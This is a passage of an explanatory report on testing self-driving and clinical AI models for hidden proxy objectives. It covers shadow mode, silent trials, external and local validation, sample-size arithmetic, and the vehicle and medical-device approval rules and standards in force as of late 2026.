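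The road tests were much easier than normal driving. They took place at one site on one day, with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a safety driver. In simulation, the same policy had completed only 8 of 30 runs through dense traffic, and 13 of the other 22 ended when it ran a red light. The road tests included no traffic lights, so they could not check for the policy's most common failure in simulation.

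A second policy, trained with a simpler reward, did nearly as well in simulation, completing 6 of 30 runs. At the real stop sign, however, the safety driver had to intervene in 16 of its 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 for the better policy. None of the simulated runs ended because of a stop-sign violation, so the simulation results did not reveal this problem. The simpler reward compared each scene with descriptions of a clear road and a collision, and may have given the policy little reason to stop at a sign. That would be a misspecified objective, but the policy may also have failed to detect the sign or the pedestrians near it.

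### What shadow mode can and cannot show

Before new software controls a car in traffic, developers can run it in shadow mode. A person or an older version of the software drives while the new version receives live sensor data and plans what it would do, but does not control the car. This gives developers real sensor data and the real mix of situations without adding any risk. They can also collect the moments when the new software disagrees with the driver, some of which will be distinguishing cases that nobody had thought of.

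But shadow mode is an open-loop test, because the new software's choices never affect the car or the traffic. If the software plans to force its way into a junction, nobody finds out whether the approaching driver would have braked. Its small steering errors don't build up, since the car's actual driver keeps it in the lane.

Shadow mode can even preserve the correlation that caused the problem. The model that learned to brake when the brake indicator light came on would do as well in shadow mode as it did on recordings, because a human would still be driving and their braking would still turn on the light.

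A policy's plans can also be hard to interpret when the vehicle doesn't carry them out. Huang and colleagues replayed recorded images to their better policy without moving the van. When a pedestrian appeared near the stop sign, the policy lowered its requested speed by only 2.4 km/h on average. It completed three quarters of the live trials there, even though such a small reduction might suggest that it would drive straight through. The researchers sensibly used the replay only to check that the policy reacted at all.

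### Safety drivers and gradual release

With a safety driver on board, the new software can control the car and affect real traffic. The driver's interventions help engineers find distinguishing cases, but they also prevent anyone from seeing what the car would have done next. Engineers can simulate the rest of the event, but the result then depends on the simulator again. A cautious driver will also intervene more often than a relaxed one, so a falling intervention rate does not necessarily mean the software has improved.

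Developers usually begin in a limited operational design domain, such as a few familiar streets in good weather. This limits the harm a fault can do but also makes faults harder to discover. Safe driving around a business park is little evidence of how a car will respond to a school bus. Each time developers add faster roads, another city or a new season, they need to look for proxies that worked only within the old limits.

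In a gradual release, a small part of the fleet gets the new software first. This works well for common faults but can be very slow for rare ones. Suppose 5% of Waymo's cars get a new version and together drive 100,000 miles a week. A fault that led to citations at the same rate as the school-bus fault, roughly one per 1.2 million miles, would take 12 weeks on average to produce its first citation. Developers can shorten the wait by sending the first cars where the relevant cases are common, such as past schools at the start and end of the school day.

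### Checking each new version

Passing all these stages is evidence about only one version of the software. Retraining can change which proxy a model relies on even if its average score stays the same, as D'Amour and colleagues' experiments with random seeds suggest. A change to one component can also expose a fault in another, as Waymo's August 2025 release did. Lambertenghi and colleagues write that updating the simulator can make it more accurate in some conditions and less accurate in others, so developers may need to recheck it even when the car has not changed.

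Repeating every test on real roads for every release would be impractical, so the survey recommends working out which earlier results a change could affect and collecting new paired runs only for those. It also calls for experiments that compare this approach with full retesting, to measure how much effort it saves and how many important failures it misses. Retesting only the part that changed is risky when the system may have learned a hidden proxy, because engineers may not know that the part is connected to the failure.

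A cheaper safeguard is to keep a library of distinguishing cases and test every release on all of them. The library should include unsigned obstacles, needless signs and school buses with their stop arms out. Developers also need to keep some cases out of training and replace them from time to time. Otherwise, engineers will adjust the software until it passes those cases, and it may learn to recognise them without learning what they were meant to test.

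## Checking a clinical model where it will be used

Clinical developers can't stage an untreated collapsed lung the way a driving team can put a foam obstacle on a test track with no warning sign in front of it. They have to find patients who have the disease without the proxy, or the proxy without the disease. They usually look for them at another hospital through external validation, which means testing a model on patients from institutions that supplied no training data.

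Most published models lose only a little accuracy on this test. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of imaging studies, could compare internal and external results in 77 cases. Performance fell by 6% on average, and by 10% or less in 60 of the 77, although the results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. A small drop suggests that a model has not learned a proxy only if the proxy would have failed at the second hospital.

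### Choosing hospitals where the proxy fails

Testing at a second hospital may not reveal a proxy if both hospitals share the scanner, referral pattern or treatment that produces it. Suppose the invented drain detector is tested at a second hospital that also takes most of its X-rays after treatment, so that 93% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain. Its sensitivity there would be 93%, compared with 95% at the first hospital. The team would report that the model transfers well, although it would still miss nearly every case in the emergency department.

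Some researchers classify test sites by how much they share with the training data. In *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025) set out a plan for testing a model that grades prostate biopsies. They call a site partly external if its scanner also supplied training images, and fully external if both its scanner and its laboratory are new to the model. Testing at fully external sites should expose a model that relies on the look of one scanner, but it would miss a proxy that depends on a nearly universal practice, such as using portable X-ray machines for the sickest patients.

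A more direct approach is to count the distinguishing cases before running the model. For each candidate hospital, the team can sort a sample of records by whether the patient has the disease and whether the suspected proxy is present. The useful hospitals have many patients with one but not the other. Different proxies may need different hospitals, such as an emergency department to test for reliance on chest drains and a clinic with only fixed machines to test for reliance on portable scans.

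If disease and hospital routine are linked at every available hospital, the team can select a group of patients in whom they are not. Researchers did this with the hip-fracture model mentioned earlier, and *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.67 when the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, weight, recent falls and other personal details. It fell to 0.52, about chance, only when they also matched the scanner and how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray. Some of the performance lost in the first step was legitimate, since a recent fall is a good reason to suspect a fracture. The second drop suggests that much of the remaining performance came from hospital routine.

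Doctors at different hospitals may also label the same image differently, which can look like a model error. Mulliqi and colleagues therefore had one experienced pathologist regrade a sample from every site.

### Estimating the drop without another hospital's data

Many developers have only one archive. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate a model's external performance from that archive alone:

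1. Train and test the model in the usual way.
2. Scramble every record, for example by moving each pixel of an X-ray to a random position or shuffling the words and letters of a discharge summary.
3. Train and test the same type of model on the scrambled records.
4. Calculate

> estimated external AUC = ordinary AUC − scrambled AUC + 0.5

A scrambled X-ray has the same number of dark and bright pixels as the original but shows no anatomy, so no doctor could make a diagnosis from it. If a model can diagnose from scrambled X-rays, the researchers assume that it is using traces of how the hospital collected the data, such as scanner settings, and that these traces will not help at other hospitals. The formula subtracts the amount by which the model's AUC on scrambled images exceeds 0.5, the AUC of guessing.

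They tried this on 13 datasets covering 207,487 patients. The table shows five of their eleven comparisons.

| Data | Ordinary AUC | Scrambled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston model tested at Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford model tested in Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
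| CT scans for interstitial lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the ordinary test overstated external AUC by 0.20, and the new estimate understated it by 0.04. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in the 0.04 average, so the new estimate's typical error, ignoring direction, is slightly larger, at about 0.05. The new estimate was closer to the external AUC than the ordinary test score was in eight of the eleven comparisons. It was least accurate for the ECGs, where it predicted that the model would have almost no ability to diagnose, but the model had some.

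The assumption behind the formula held up fairly well. The models trained on scrambled records had an average AUC of only 0.52 on scrambled records from other hospitals, so very little of what they had learned carried over. But the method can miss a proxy that has a shape or position and hardly changes the image's overall brightness. A thin tube such as a chest drain might be one. The method can also mistake a real sign of disease for a proxy if the disease makes the whole image lighter or darker. Ong Ly and colleagues say that the estimate is not a lower limit on performance, and suggest that developers who know more about the task replace the scrambling with other changes, such as hiding the lungs. A low estimate is a good reason to look for outside data, which developers still need when the estimate is high.

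Adding a second hospital to the training data does not reliably help. At Stanford, a model trained on X-rays from Boston and the NIH had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.73 for the model trained on Boston's alone. Compton and Zhang (2023), in *When More is Less*, tried combinations of four X-ray collections and nine findings. In 43% of these settings, a model trained on two hospitals was less accurate for its worst-served group of patients than a model trained on one. They attribute this to the link between hospital and disease that pooling creates, the same link that Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model relied on. Balancing the data removed the link in some cases but did not always improve the model.

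### Broad validation or local validation

Researchers disagree about whether external validation should remain the standard test. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose replacing it with local validation, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients before using it and repeats the test regularly. Their best argument concerns models that use information about how care is delivered, such as when staff order a test, because hospitals have good reasons to differ in these routines. They write that if a model that predicts readmission worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. They also cite a study that tested a model of patient deaths at 179 American facilities and found that differences in patients and data between facilities significantly affected its performance. In the journal version,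 *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), they add that staff at different hospitals may act differently on the same recommendation.

Van Calster and colleagues agree that no model is ever finally validated, but conclude that researchers should test promising models at many more places. One model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 had an average AUC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, but the results varied so much that the expected range for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. A hospital that tested the model only on its own patients would get one result somewhere in that range, whereas every other hospital can use the full set of results to estimate how the model will perform before collecting any data. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* similarly argues that each success in a different setting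 makes success in an untested one more likely. Developers with data from several hospitals can get some of this benefit early by training on all but one hospital, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each hospital. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* recommends this because the result of a single external test can depend heavily on which dataset the researchers choose.

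The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study before any hospital starts using a model. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) sensibly suggest using the model's intended setting to decide how much testing is enough. A model built for one Manchester hospital needs a thorough test on that hospital's patients, and good results from Australia add little. A model for every British hospital needs tests at many of them.

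Hidden proxies strengthen the case for testing at several hospitals. A local test reflects the hospital's own practices, so if chest drains and collapsed lungs usually appear together in its X-rays, a model that detects drains instead of collapsed lungs will pass. Youssef and colleagues also recommend tuning the model on local records, which could make it rely more on the local proxy. The fault might then appear only when the hospital changed its scanner or began to X-ray patients earlier. Tests at varied hospitals are more likely to reveal such a fault beforehand, but they can't show that a particular hospital's data will reach the model in a usable form.

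### How many patients a hospital needs

Local validation is also slow when the disease is rare. Suppose a model found 90% of collapsed lungs in earlier tests, and a hospital wants to know whether its sensitivity has fallen to 80% there. Only patients with a collapsed lung provide information about sensitivity. The number required is approximately

> cases = [1.645 × √(s₀(1 − s₀)) + 0.842 × √(s₁(1 − s₁))]² ÷ (s₀ − s₁)²

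where s₀ is the expected sensitivity and s₁ the lower one that the hospital wants to be able to detect. The constant 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real drop to s₁. With s₀ = 0.9 and s₁ = 0.8, the square roots are 0.3 and 0.4, and the formula gives 0.69 ÷ 0.01, or 69 cases. If 1% of X-rays show a collapsed lung, the hospital needs about 6,900 X-rays. The last column assumes that it takes 20 a day.

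| Drop in sensitivity | Collapsed lungs needed | X-rays needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 20 | 2,000 | 100 days |
| 90% to 80% | 69 | 6,900 | 11 months |
| 90% to 85% | 253 | 25,300 | 3½ years |

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller group, usually those with the disease. Collecting that many would take this hospital between 16 months and almost three years.

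The wait can be much longer if the hospital wants the answer for patients without a drain. It then needs 69 collapsed lungs with no drain. In a hospital like the invented archive, where only 5% of collapsed lungs lack one, that means 1,380 collapsed lungs and 138,000 X-rays, or about 19 years. In the emergency department, where 95% lack one, 7,300 X-rays would do, which is one year. The choice of department therefore matters far more than the size of the test. (A model that relied entirely on drains would give itself away within a few cases. The larger numbers are for a model that relies on them partly, as the real chest X-ray models seemed to.)

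A hospital can shorten the wait by collecting cases from several years of records, as long as someone also looks for cases that doctors missed at the time. But old records don't test the live connection between the hospital's systems and the model, and that connection can fail too.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients while the staff treating them can't see its output. It is the clinical counterpart of a driving company's shadow mode, and a careful one goes through five steps:

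1. Connect the model to the hospital's live data, and check that the images and test results arrive complete and in time to be useful.
2. Store the output where the treating staff can't see it, and have a separate team manage it.
3. Before the first patient, write down the alert threshold, the number of cases needed and the results that would stop the trial or cancel the launch. Without this, a team that sees a poor result can move the threshold until it looks better.
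4. Wait until the patients' outcomes are known, and compare them with the stored output.
5. Inspect the cases where the model and the doctors disagreed. Reviewers should see these mixed with cases of agreement, and should not know which are which.

The disagreements are the best place to look for a proxy. If most of the patients that only the model flagged have chest drains and healthy lungs, the model may be detecting the drains, and the team can test for that.

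*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which this procedure kept a faulty model away from patients. The model used ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a kidney swelling that often goes away by itself, to predict which children would need surgery. The team had trained it on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients, and its AUC on a random fifth of the data was 0.90. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, with 523 scans from 150 patients, the AUC was 0.50. The model flagged every kidney, so it found all the children who needed surgery but cleared none of the others.

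The main cause of the model's poor performance was the image format, because the training images were processed JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before passing them to the model, its AUC rose to about 0.85. They had first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had a blocked right kidney, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney made almost no difference. They then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial with 711 scans from 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the model version, though the model still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that did not need surgery.

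The original fault looks like a capability failure, because a model that flags everything is not competently pursuing any goal. Also, if all the training images were JPEGs, their format could not have predicted who needed surgery. But an external validation study might well have missed the fault, because researchers normally convert all images to the format the model expects.

The second trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It included 75 scans of blocked kidneys, slightly more than the 69 cases in the calculation above, but they came from only 28 children, and repeated scans of one child are not independent. The trial also judged the model's answers by whether surgeons had operated, so a model could score well by learning the surgeons' habits, much as the first Epic sepsis model picked up doctors' suspicions.

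Good examples are still scarce. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for evidence on how clinical models perform after development and found 18 suitable studies, mostly from rich countries. In one, researchers followed a blood-culture model in real time while withholding its output, and its performance stayed stable as clinical conditions changed. El Arab and colleagues conclude that silent evaluation has no standard method yet. The name isn't standard either. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as alternatives.

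### What changes when staff see the output

A silent trial can't show how doctors will respond to the model. A radiologist might notice an untreated collapsed lung that the model missed, or might trust the low score and look less carefully. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that silent use can't establish whether a model saves time. El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which a language model made readers of brain scans more accurate on average but also led them to change some correct decisions to wrong ones.

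Treatment prompted by the model also changes the outcomes that researchers use to judge it. Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will deteriorate without extra care. It flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Once staff can see the alerts, they treat all 200 and prevent 60 of the 80 deteriorations.

| | Silent trial | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
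| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Share of alerts that seem correct | 40% | 10% |

The model flagged exactly the same people and helped to protect 60 of them, yet by both measures it seems to have got much worse. El Arab and colleagues cite research showing that this effect can make a successful model appear to fail, and that ignoring it can lead to harmful retraining. In this example, the old model's success would create a misleading correlation in the live records. Because those records show how the flagged patients did with treatment, a model retrained on them would learn that these patients are at fairly low risk, and might stop flagging them.

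A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing patients whose doctors see the output with similar patients whose doctors don't. It measures the combined effect of the model and the staff on patients' health, as the Swedish mammography trial did. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found 86 such trials, of which 70 reported a positive main result. Disappointing trials are less likely to be published, so the real success rate is probably lower. Few products reach such a trial. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports a study that found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States.

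The main obstacle to a randomised trial is recruiting enough patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 9%, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group. A hospital with 5,000 suitable patients a year would take more than five years to recruit them, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Researchers can get an answer sooner by measuring, for example, the time until patients receive antibiotics, but faster treatment doesn't always improve health. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as a cheaper way to assess a model before paying for a randomised trial.

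A trial can also show a benefit even though the model has learned a proxy. If the model helps the 90% of patients who resemble its training data and harms the other 10%, the average outcome may still improve. Investigators who suspect a proxy should therefore plan to report separately on the cases where the proxy and the intended objective would lead to different outputs, though a trial large enough to measure the average effect will often include too few of these cases to measure the effect on them.

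Hospitals that can't run a full trial can compromise by introducing the model in phases. They start with one ward, or use the model only as a second reader, and extend its role as results come in. In one programme that El Arab and colleagues describe, consultants reviewed cases a second time after the model, and staff systematically tracked the cases it had missed. If a hospital chooses the order of its wards at random, it can also compare wards that have the model with those that don't yet have it. Each phase has to last long enough to include the rare cases.

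## What approval rules and standards ask for

As of December 2026, no major approval rule for vehicles or medical devices explicitly requires developers to test a model on cases where a proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour. Several rules come close, because they require evidence about rare situations or unfamiliar settings that a developer would struggle to produce without such a test. But a company that chooses all its own scenarios or hospitals can comply in good faith without ever testing cases such as a fallen tree without a sign or a collapsed lung without a chest drain.

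### The UN regulation on automated driving

Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval, in which an authority has to approve a vehicle model before anyone can sell it. In June 2026, countries at the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for two matching sets of rules on automated driving systems (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). UN Regulation 185 is for type-approval countries. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it is not yet in force. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in that group should start a process to adopt some or all of it, or explain in writing why it can't.

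Under the draft UN rules, a manufacturer must show that its automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to a law firm's summary (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). It does so with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Regulators also audit the manufacturer's safety management and check that its scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Simulators must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

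The rules contain few fixed tests. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules.

A fallen tree with no sign is reasonably foreseeable, so an auditor should expect the scenarios to include one, and a car that brakes only for signs would fail it. A less obvious proxy could go undetected, because nobody may think of the situation that would expose it. The manufacturer must cover foreseeable situations but doesn't have to compare two versions of the same scene, so a car could pass every scenario without anyone learning what it was responding to.

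This is less likely if the assessor can add test cases. According to Sidley's interpretation in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft lets authorities ask for demonstrations or additional testing. The engineering body SAE proposed more specific wording in April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It would let assessors identify situations missing from the manufacturer's tests and request evidence about them. They could also vary the tested scenarios to check that the evidence is representative. An assessor could then insist on a test without the warning signs, but someone would first have to suspect that the signs mattered.

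The comparison with a human driver could also hide a wrong objective if manufacturers compare only average results. As an invented example, suppose careful human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance, two of them with unsigned obstacles. A car that had half as many of the other 98 crashes but ten times as many with unsigned obstacles would have 49 + 20 = 69 crashes, well below the human total. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs asks manufacturers to explain how they apply the comparison, without presuming that any one method is better. That wording allows manufacturers to compare results situation by situation but does not require it.

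### After approval

Manufacturers must keep monitoring their vehicles on the road. At a UN meeting in October 2026, the European Commission presented research on measures that might warn of danger before a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883 in a dataset with 1,402 crashes. Following distance would miss most failures like those of Waymo's cars at school buses, because a car can drive past a stopped bus while keeping a normal distance from everything around it. Counting traffic violations would be a better way to detect those failures.

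Retraining can also introduce a proxy. A UN document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that must be validated and assessed again. A Dutch proposal from October would instead regulate AI mainly through the company's internal processes, without AI tests for each product or fresh approval of model updates. That would be quicker, but someone would still have to run the new model on the distinguishing cases, because good processes can only ensure that the company keeps a library of them.

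Regulators know that the new rules are unfinished. The UK has pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. Japan wants the group to consider special requirements for end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the manoeuvre, because investigators may be unable to find out why such a model failed.

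### European, British and Chinese rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) governs vehicles that drive themselves within a set area, between fixed points or in a car park. Its definition of critical scenarios includes unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability, so a manufacturer can't leave out a case that distinguishes the intended objective from the wrong one just because it is rare. Its technical annexes include a test with an obstacle blocking the lane and another with a harmless object, such as a manhole cover, for which the vehicle should not brake hard. These tests check for both missed and needless stops, as a paired test does, but they don't vary the cue that might have caused them. The European Commission (2025) has published guidance on the tests that the approval authority carries out itself.

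The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The word "overall" suggests an average across all driving, but the reference to comparable situations could support a separate comparison for unsigned obstacles. An authority worried that a vehicle has learned a proxy for the intended goal should choose the second reading.

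For most uses, the EU also limits a vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian register of EU law. The limit restricts the harm a hidden proxy could do, though it was not designed for that purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit for automated valet parking. The change took effect on 24 March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). Parking is a sensible use to start with, because the cars move slowly in a few known places.

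The main requirements of the EU's AI Act do not apply directly to vehicles. Fernández Llorca et al. (2025) explain that the European Commission has to build them into later vehicle rules. They also point out that these requirements depend on whether an AI system is a "safety component", a term that other EU laws use for parts a machine could run without. But in a self-driving car, nearly every part that matters for safety is also necessary for driving.

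Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally without a human monitoring it. Ministers must set safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the choice of tests to later regulations, and the government has planned for the full system to operate from the second half of 2027. Two of the Act's provisions could help expose a wrong objective. Withholding safety information from the government can be a crime, and independent inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. The inspectors might obtain the training records that outsiders lacked in the Waymo cases.

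China published a mandatory national standard on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### The American approach

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment and crash protection. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force. Federal regulators therefore don't examine these systems before release, though states such as California require permits.

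NHTSA acts mainly after vehicles are deployed. It requires companies to report certain crashes and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. It calls these reports a primary source of information about potential defects. Crash reports alone would not have revealed Waymo's school-bus failures, which caused no collisions.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on roadworks, safety cases and advanced testing methods. The public can comment until July 2027. A company could follow such guidance and run distinguishing cases, but it could also legally ignore it.

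### Engineering standards for vehicles

Voluntary technical standards fill some of the gaps, and manufacturers often cite them as evidence in a safety case. ISO 21448 (2022) is the most relevant to goal misgeneralisation because it concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. A search for distinguishing cases would meet this requirement well. A large amount of ordinary driving might also meet it, but would find such cases much less efficiently.

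ISO 34502 (2022) offers a more systematic way to generate motorway scenarios. It builds them from three kinds of disturbance: something interferes with the sensors, other traffic does something difficult, or the vehicle becomes hard to control. A missing warning sign doesn't fit neatly into any of these, so developers using the standard should also generate scenarios by removing each cue that usually accompanies a hazard in their training data.

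UL 4600 (2020), an American standard for vehicles without a human driver, requires a complete safety case and an independent assessment of it. Its long lists of problems, which a developer must either address or give a reason for leaving out, help prevent oversights. The standard does not set a pass mark or prescribe particular road tests.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals specifically with AI in vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles*, it describes properties of AI systems that can support a claim that the risk is not unreasonable, and it focuses on machine learning without giving details for particular methods. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies it to a learned object detector. Detectors typically fail by missing or misidentifying something, so the example is less useful for a planner that registers a tree correctly and drives on.

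GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes a UN working group's draft document on AI risks. The draft lists distribution shift and insufficient test coverage as risks, and gives examples of how to manage each. Both risks are good reasons to look for cases that distinguish the intended objective from a wrong one, but the draft's examples are not requirements.

### Medical devices

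Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which a developer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This comparison would not expose a proxy that both devices had learned from similar archives.

The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, published in January 2025, recommends testing on data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients, and reporting results separately for relevant groups. Separate results for untreated patients would expose an X-ray model that had learned to detect chest drains instead of the disease. Reporting by age, sex and race alone could miss the problem, because most patients in each group may have been treated. These are recommendations, so developers can propose other ways to meet the law.

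A separate FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, covers predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a developer describes which changes it expects to make to a model, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The plan is an unusually good place to include cases that show whether a model has learned the wrong objective. For example, if it includes a set of X-rays of collapsed lungs without chest drains and a minimum sensitivity on them, every retrained version has to pass that test. The FDA does not require such a set, but a reviewer could ask for one.

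In the EU, most diagnostic software needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks medical devices. The law requires a clinical evaluation, which may use existing data rather than a new trial. The AI Act will add requirements on training and test data, including that the data take account of the particular setting where the system will operate, as far as its intended purpose requires. This is one of the requirements in these laws that comes closest to a distinguishing test. An archive of treated patients would not represent an emergency department, so a developer selling to emergency departments would need images of untreated collapsed lungs.

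These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest.

In 2024 the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, began an experimental programme called the AI Airlock. A small number of developers work with the regulator on questions that existing rules handle poorly, such as how to monitor a model after release. The MHRA could use the programme to try out tests for proxy objectives before requiring them of all developers. Taking part does not amount to approval.

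### Research checklists

Medical researchers have also agreed standards for designing, reporting and judging studies of AI. Journals and reviewers can enforce these to some extent.

| Standard | Purpose | Closest link to a distinguishing case |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting studies of prediction models | Report how the setting, patients, predictors and outcome differ between training and test data |
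| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging whether such studies are biased or unsuitable for an intended use | Consider whether people determined the outcome without knowing the predictors |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Reporting early, small-scale use with patients | Report significant errors and their apparent causes |
| FUTURE-AI (2025) | Designing and deploying trustworthy medical AI | Test at other sites and against realistic variations in the data |

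TRIPOD+AI covers what researchers report, not how good the model is, so a study could follow it perfectly and still describe a model that detects drains instead of disease. Readers could spot the problem more easily if the paper disclosed that all the images came from a ward where patients already had drains.

PROBAST+AI's question would have been useful for assessing Epic's first sepsis model, because the model's label depended on clinicians recognising sepsis and its inputs included their antibiotic orders. FUTURE-AI comes closest to recommending the right kind of test, but a developer could follow it by varying image brightness and scanner while leaving the link between drains and disease intact.

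### A safety case for a learned component

A safety case can include distinguishing cases even if no rule lists them. AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for building the part of the case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages:

1. Define what the component has to do for the whole system to be safe, and where it will operate.
2. Turn this into requirements for the model that someone can test.
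3. Specify and collect the data, and justify why they are suitable.
4. Train the model and record the main choices.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers did not use.
6. Install the model in the full system, test it there and plan how to monitor it.

Each stage produces evidence and an argument that connects the evidence to a safety claim. Developers return to an earlier stage if they find a problem. The third stage is the natural point to check whether the training data contain obstacles without signs, and the fifth to run a paired test on scenes the training team has never used.

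Suppose the claim is "braking depends on the obstacle, not the sign". Taken literally, it is wrong even for a good driver, who eases off the accelerator at a warning sign. The second stage should therefore narrow it to the decision to stop. A short fragment of the case might then look like this, with invented results:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight, on roads with a limit of up to 40 mph, the car's decision to stop depends on the obstacle and not on the warning sign |
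| Evidence: obstacle without sign | The car stopped safely in all 600 simulated scenes |
| Evidence: sign without obstacle | The car slowed slightly but did not stop in any of the same 600 scenes |
| Evidence: test track | The team repeated 60 of the unsigned scenes with foam obstacles, and the car stopped every time |
| Remaining doubt | The 600 scenes use only 40 basic layouts, and the car might rely on another cue, such as traffic slowing ahead |
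| Condition for withdrawing the claim | The car fails to stop for an unsigned obstacle that its sensors detected, or the team retrains the model |

If the 600 scenes were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate for unsigned obstacles below 0.5%, with 95% confidence. If scenes with the same layout nearly always give the same result, they amount to only about 40 tests, and the limit rises to 7.5%. The 60 track runs give a limit of 5% at best. An assessor might accept these figures for a trial with a safety driver but not for a driverless fleet.

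There is fairly strong evidence that the sign was not the main cause of stopping. The evidence against other proxies is weaker because the team removed only the sign. The next test should also remove the slowing traffic.

A known weakness of safety cases is that people write them to support a conclusion they already hold. Charles Haddon-Cave made this criticism in his 2009 inquiry into the explosion of a British military aircraft that killed 14 people. The team that wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades. A car company with millions of uneventful miles could make the same mistake. It helps to state in advance what would defeat the safety claim and to have an outsider try to defeat it.

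### What the two sectors could borrow

The independent randomised trial is the most useful practice that car companies could adopt from medicine. Waymo's own employees carried out the comparison described earlier between its cars and human drivers. Car companies could run randomised trials more easily than hospitals can, because they can randomly assign software versions to cars and let outside researchers analyse the results.

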